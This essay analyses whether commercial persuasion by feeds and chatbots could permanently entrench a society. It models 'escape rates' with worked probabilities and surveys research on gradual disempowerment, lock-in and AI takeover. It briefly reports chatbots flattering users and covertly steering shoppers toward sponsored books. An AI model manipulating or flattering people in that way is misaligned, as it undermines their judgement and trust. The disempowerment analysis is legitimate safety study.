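An outcome is irrecoverable only when no realistic way back remains. The settlement that limits teenagers' time on Instagram came nearly five years after the states began investigating Meta, which is slow but still a way back. Even a bad arrangement that lasts for generations can be recoverable. Whether it is depends on the escape rate, the chance that a society leaves an entrenched state in a given year.

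### Lasting a long time and lasting for ever

Suppose commercial persuasion has badly weakened a country's ability to correct itself, and every year there is a 2% chance that a new law, an invention or a scandal restores that ability. Almost every country in this position would eventually recover, but the average wait would be 50 years, which is most of a working life. The chance that the damage lasts a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the chance that it lasts five centuries is about 1 in 24,000.

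Now suppose the rate starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, perhaps because each generation of reformers has fewer reporters, records and allies than the last. Adding up the yearly rates gives the total hazard:

20 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.005 + … = 0.8

The probability that this country never escapes is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. For the first 20 years, its chance of escape is exactly the same as the other country's. But if it is still stuck after a century, its chance of ever escaping is only about 1 in 40.

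The result would change if the escape rate stopped falling at some small value. At 0.1% a year, for example, half of the countries still stuck after a century would escape within the next 700 years, and half of the rest within 700 years after that. So a condition can last for ever only if the rate of escape from it keeps falling towards zero fast enough.

Each separate way out adds to the annual chance of getting out. If elections supply 1.5 of the 2 percentage points and new inventions supply the other 0.5, a government that abolishes elections raises the average wait to 200 years, but the country still gets out. Entrenchment is permanent only if every way out closes. The debate over whether commercial persuasion could do irrecoverable damage is therefore about what could close them all.

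### What would count as permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets two conditions for permanent human disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over where their civilisation is heading, and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining that influence.

People have meaningful influence, in this sense, if they can use suitable institutions to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and change the rules for how AI operates. They don't have to supervise every machine. Heavy dependence on AI therefore doesn't by itself meet the first condition, and a temporary loss of control doesn't meet the second.

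Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a society's failure to recover by some chosen date doesn't prove that it never will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country's condition is permanent and a 90% chance that the country can escape it, with a 2% probability of doing so each year. If the country is still stuck after 20 years, the probability that its condition is permanent rises only to 14%. After a century it is 46%, and after two centuries 86%. Ranked feeds are about 20 years old, so even if they had damaged collective self-correction from the start, the persistence of that damage would be very weak evidence that it is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

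Evidence of harm to individuals can't settle this either. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment that happens in particular situations in conversations with Claude, and they distinguish it from the more permanent, structural kind. For example, a man who sends his sister a cruel message written by a chatbot may regret it and apologise within days.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts a civilisation as an unrecoverable dystopia only if it is permanently stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". A country that debates its content feeds poorly but cures diseases and raises happy children would not qualify. It might become one later if it kept making serious mistakes and could not correct any of them.

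### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

The escape rate might fall through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each period in power to secure one twice as long. They can start with much less than permanent control. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make an arrangement permanent.

How long the leaders' rule lasts depends on their odds at each stage. If the first stage is 10 years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each one, their chance of surviving 17 stages is about 17%. Those stages total 1.3 million years, so for most purposes the result might as well be permanent. But with fixed odds at each stage, the leaders will certainly lose power eventually. They have a real chance of ruling forever only if the risk also shrinks from stage to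 stage. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

MacAskill gives two general reasons why advanced AI could make regimes last longer. First, it could remove limits that rulers have always faced: they die, they fail to choose their successors' values, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their goals. Second, it could remove many of the shocks that have brought down past regimes, including rebellions, natural disasters and the rulers' own mistakes. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot, so the turbulence so far does not rule out a lasting outcome.

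Commercial companies have shown little sign that they can use one period of dominance to secure a longer one. MySpace failed to do so. Google paid billions to stay the default search engine, but a judge has limited new agreements to one year at a time. A practice such as engagement ranking lasts better than any single company because it can survive a change in which companies lead. But nobody uses the profits from one decade of engagement ranking to guarantee the practice for two more. Companies spend them on their own growth, and would drop the practice if something else paid better.

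### When the repair tools wear out too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the escape rate to fall without leaders of this kind. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

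If AI takes over most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. People without wages have less to spend, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to please voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each company and ministry hands a little more work to AI because its competitors are doing so.

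Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state could repair a failing economy, or that a healthy culture could discipline the state, because these systems can harm each other as easily as they can help. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If a government supports everyone who has lost work to AI, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

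Remedies for persuasion have the same problem. A government that can order feeds to show healthier political content can also use that power to favor itself, and citizens would then depend on its restraint.

But the central part of the argument fits commercial persuasion poorly. An advertising business needs people with money. No shoe company will pay to reach a population that can't afford shoes, so a feed that impoverished its users would destroy its own income. This gives users some protection, though mass unemployment would weaken it. Even today it covers only the harms that stop people buying things, and a public can keep buying things even if it is very bad at noticing political mistakes.

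Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar protection in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to lose out to others, which limited how far those ideas could spread. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even if no people believed them. They could also produce new ones faster than people learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of things like mass spam.

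Commercial persuasion might lower the escape rate more directly by damaging the means of correction. Suppose a society can escape only if it notices the problem, spreads the news, argues about it openly and acts, and that it has a 2% chance of doing all four in a given year. If persuasion systems cut the chance of success at each step by a third, the overall chance is multiplied by (2/3)⁴ and falls to about 0.4% a year, which raises the average wait from 50 years to about 250. This is the best reason to take the worry seriously, because moderate damage at several steps can add centuries to the wait. But the chance of escape doesn't fall to zero unless one of the steps becomes impossible or the damage keeps getting worse.

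*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that disempowerment would keep getting worse, because each time a decision bypasses people, they lose some of the practice they need to make the next one. In the end they would still have their votes but lack the expertise and standing to challenge what the machines decide. The paper describes an imagined world of about 2049 and offers no measurements.

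Lost skills can usually be recovered. American newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, but a university can train a reporter in a year or two. The loss would be much harder to repair if nobody remembered why people had wanted reporters.

### Ten countries or one

A civilisation's escape rate also depends on how alike its parts are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has historically been resilient because its many parts tended not to fail for the same reasons. It also says that loss of control can build up from many small handovers, each often sensible by itself.

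If ten countries each have a 2% chance of escaping in any year, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are still stuck after a century is about 2 in a billion. If they use the same services, have the same problems and can only escape together, the chance is 13%. A country that escapes also shows the others how to do it.

Commercial persuasion is unusually uniform. A few companies run the largest feeds for most of the world outside China, and chatbots from rival companies tend to move people's opinions in similar ways. But the laws differ greatly. Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts and the European Union is challenging infinite scroll, while American courts have mostly left the design of feeds alone. These differences keep the escape rate up even when the software is the same everywhere.

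### Ways out that are hard to close

Competition among persuaders could make recovery possible. If a company makes money from a false belief, somebody else can often make money by attacking it. For example, the maker of a competing product would gladly tell the public that a popular herbal supplement damages the liver. But rivals threaten individual companies and beliefs much more than they threaten commercial persuasion as a practice, since the competitor would probably spread the news through targeted ads.

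New technology can also remove the practice. Ranked feeds replaced chronological ones within a few years, and chatbots may replace feeds, though a new product can be worse than the one it replaces. MacAskill thinks this source of disruption would end at "technological maturity", the hypothetical point at which people have invented essentially everything that can be invented. Until then, a business built on one kind of software is unlikely to last for centuries.

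Entrenchment could also weaken as one generation replaces another. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. Children often abandon their parents' opinions and apps. Companies could make this less likely by selling parents AI tutors that teach children the parents' views, a possibility raised in the 2021 essay on AI persuasion. Even without such products, people who have never known a different kind of feed may not think to ask for one.

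Physical facts can also expose false beliefs. The supplement will go on damaging livers however many people believe in it, and each case gives a doctor another chance to notice. This works best when the harm is quick and easy to trace. It works slowly for something like climate change, where fossil fuel use was deeply entrenched before the danger became clear.

Governments can act on a whole market at once, which no customer can do. India banned TikTok in 2020, but many of its users moved to Instagram and got much the same kind of feed. To end the practice, a government would have to ban that kind of feed on every platform, which is politically harder but well within a modern state's powers.

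Powerful people have selfish reasons to keep some of these ways open. Directors, shareholders and ministers don't want to lose control, so they could ask a capable AI adviser whether a proposed change would take away their power, and refuse if it would. The usual reply is that cautious companies would lose out to competitors, since a company that lets software decide in seconds may take the market from one that waits a week for its directors. The directors' self-interest also may not protect the public, because they could keep firm control of a company while its feed weakened everyone else's ability to object to it.

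### The case that people will fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology hurts them. He says that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, all the feedback makes things worse and nobody pushes back hard enough to matter. He objects that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike.

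Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. A prediction of disaster can also prove false if it frightens enough people into preventing the disaster. His term "social singularity" describes a sudden change in society that is caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough and might redirect or stop it.

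This is a good objection to any forecast in which the public doesn't react. It also suggests that the escape rate might rise as an arrangement gets worse, because more people have a reason to attack it. The earlier example instead used an escape rate that halves.

But resistance doesn't always lead to correction. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this doesn't guarantee that they will escape one set by AI systems cleverer than they are.

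His examples are also mostly about jobs, and people who lose their jobs know it. Commercial persuasion creates a weaker grievance. Jedlička expects people to resist when they feel something threatens their freedom, but most shoppers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books didn't notice, and people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. Some might even campaign to keep the chatbot. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", companies and workers whose income depends on AI, and he expects people attached to AI companions to join them. The strongest movement against feeds so far is about children, whose parents can see them staying up late.

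### Does somebody have to want it?

MacAskill discusses seven developments that could make an arrangement last for an extremely long time. The first four give people more control over the future, and the last three reduce the shocks that might upset their plans.

| Development | How it could make an arrangement last | Who has to want what |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | AI systems enforce a constitution and keep copies of the original system to check for drift | A dominant power has to want its rules to last |
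| Immortality | Rulers, or digital copies of them, never die | Rulers have to want to stay in power |
| Designed beings | People choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of their children | People only have to prefer the values of their own time |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | Each person has to want this for themselves |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions disturb the existing order | Nobody |
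| Global concentration of power | No outside rival exerts pressure | Usually a ruler who refuses to give up power |
| Dominance of defence over attack | Nobody can take what others hold | Owners have to want to keep what they have |

Most of these need someone who at least wants to keep power or property. MacAskill's historical examples of entrenched values are even more deliberate. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them over 20 years, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. His other cases include Mary I, Elizabeth I, Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, who all suppressed their opponents deliberately rather than as a side effect of commerce.

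Technological maturity would help keep commercial persuasion systems entrenched without anyone intending it. But it only preserves whatever is already there, so it would not have caused the entrenchment.

Designed beings are the most likely way for commerce to make values permanent without anyone wanting it. Companies already design their chatbots' behavior partly around what customers like. If AI systems came to do most of society's thinking, and each new version learned from people whose tastes the last version had shaped, the values of one decade might carry over into all later ones. The model of belief lock-in described earlier has this structure, although its errors persist only when trust is high enough. But companies will redesign their systems as customers' tastes change, so the values would stay fixed only if all other influences on those tastes also stopped changing them.

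Self-modification could also become a product. A very devout man might pay to make his faith immune to doubt, and his neighbours might feel they had to do the same to prove their sincerity. Nobody can sell this yet, and ordinary persuasion is a weak substitute, since most of AI's effect on political opinions wears off within months.

*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a hypothetical version with no such technology. People choose AI advisers that suit what they already believe, and increasingly defer to them. Groups with the same adviser then hand over their resources to it, and the advisers trade with one another on their behalf. Every step is a purchase or a convenience, and together they leave society in stable camps whose members no argument can persuade. The story is coherent, but it depends on people never switching advisers, even when the advice goes badly, and so far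 AI subscribers have been quick to leave.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their Forethought paper, also think that the world's values might stabilise without any dedicated effort. They name a combination of conditions that might be enough: technological maturity, human immortality, and AI systems that people can easily and reliably align with any goal and that are equally competent whatever that goal is. Under the last condition, no set of values would have much advantage over another, so competition would stop replacing one set with another.

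Commercial persuasion, by contrast, exists because some messages sell better than others, and companies keep changing their messages to find those that do. A world as settled as the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would have little room for an advertising industry. Competition might still keep the practice of persuasion going, as it has for two decades, but competition is a poor way to preserve any particular belief.

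Some bad arrangements survive even though everyone hates them. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. No citizen dares to stop, so the shocks continue even without a tyrant to enforce them. Social media feeds that people would pay to abolish are a much milder example of the same kind of trap.

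But a trap like this holds only while people act alone. If the citizens could hold one vote and trust the result, they would end the shocks immediately. A single law could likewise release the students who wanted everyone off TikTok. So whether a commercial trap is permanent depends on whether people keep the ability to decide things together. A company can sell advertisements without completely destroying that ability, and most companies would lose by destroying it, since they rely on courts to enforce their contracts.

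Commerce alone therefore seems able to lower the escape rate, perhaps for generations, but not to bring it to zero. That would require technologies that don't yet exist, or someone who wanted the result to last.

### Leaving the door open

A ruler who wants to stay in power permanently may take over a society weakened by commercial persuasion before it recovers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year the society has a 2% chance of recovering and a 0.5% chance of such a takeover. The chance that the takeover happens first is 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%. If persuasion systems halve the annual chance of recovery, this rises to 33%, although a takeover is no more likely in any given year. Damage that would be temporary by itself can therefore contribute to a permanent outcome.

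The ruler would also inherit persuasion systems that are easy to redirect. In the book experiment, new instructions alone made a neutral assistant effective at selling, and a feed's owner can change its weights just as easily. A system that already reaches most of a country every day, and has data on what each person responds to, would be valuable to someone who wanted to build support for a government. It might still fail, because people judge politicians differently from books, and rival feeds could carry the opposing case.

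The person who wants permanence could come from the industry itself. MacAskill allows that the dominant power in his scenario could be a company, and many companies would like to last for ever. A company that gained that much power and used AI to keep it would be entrenching itself deliberately, as a tyrant would, even if nobody had intended the weakness that made this possible.

Whether a society is still stuck when AGI arrives matters more here than how long the damage lasts. MacAskill expects AGI to make permanent institutions possible, and in August 2025 he cited a forecasting site that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. If a society that was already stuck in 2025 had a 2% chance of escaping each year, it would have about a two-in-three chance of still being stuck in 2045.
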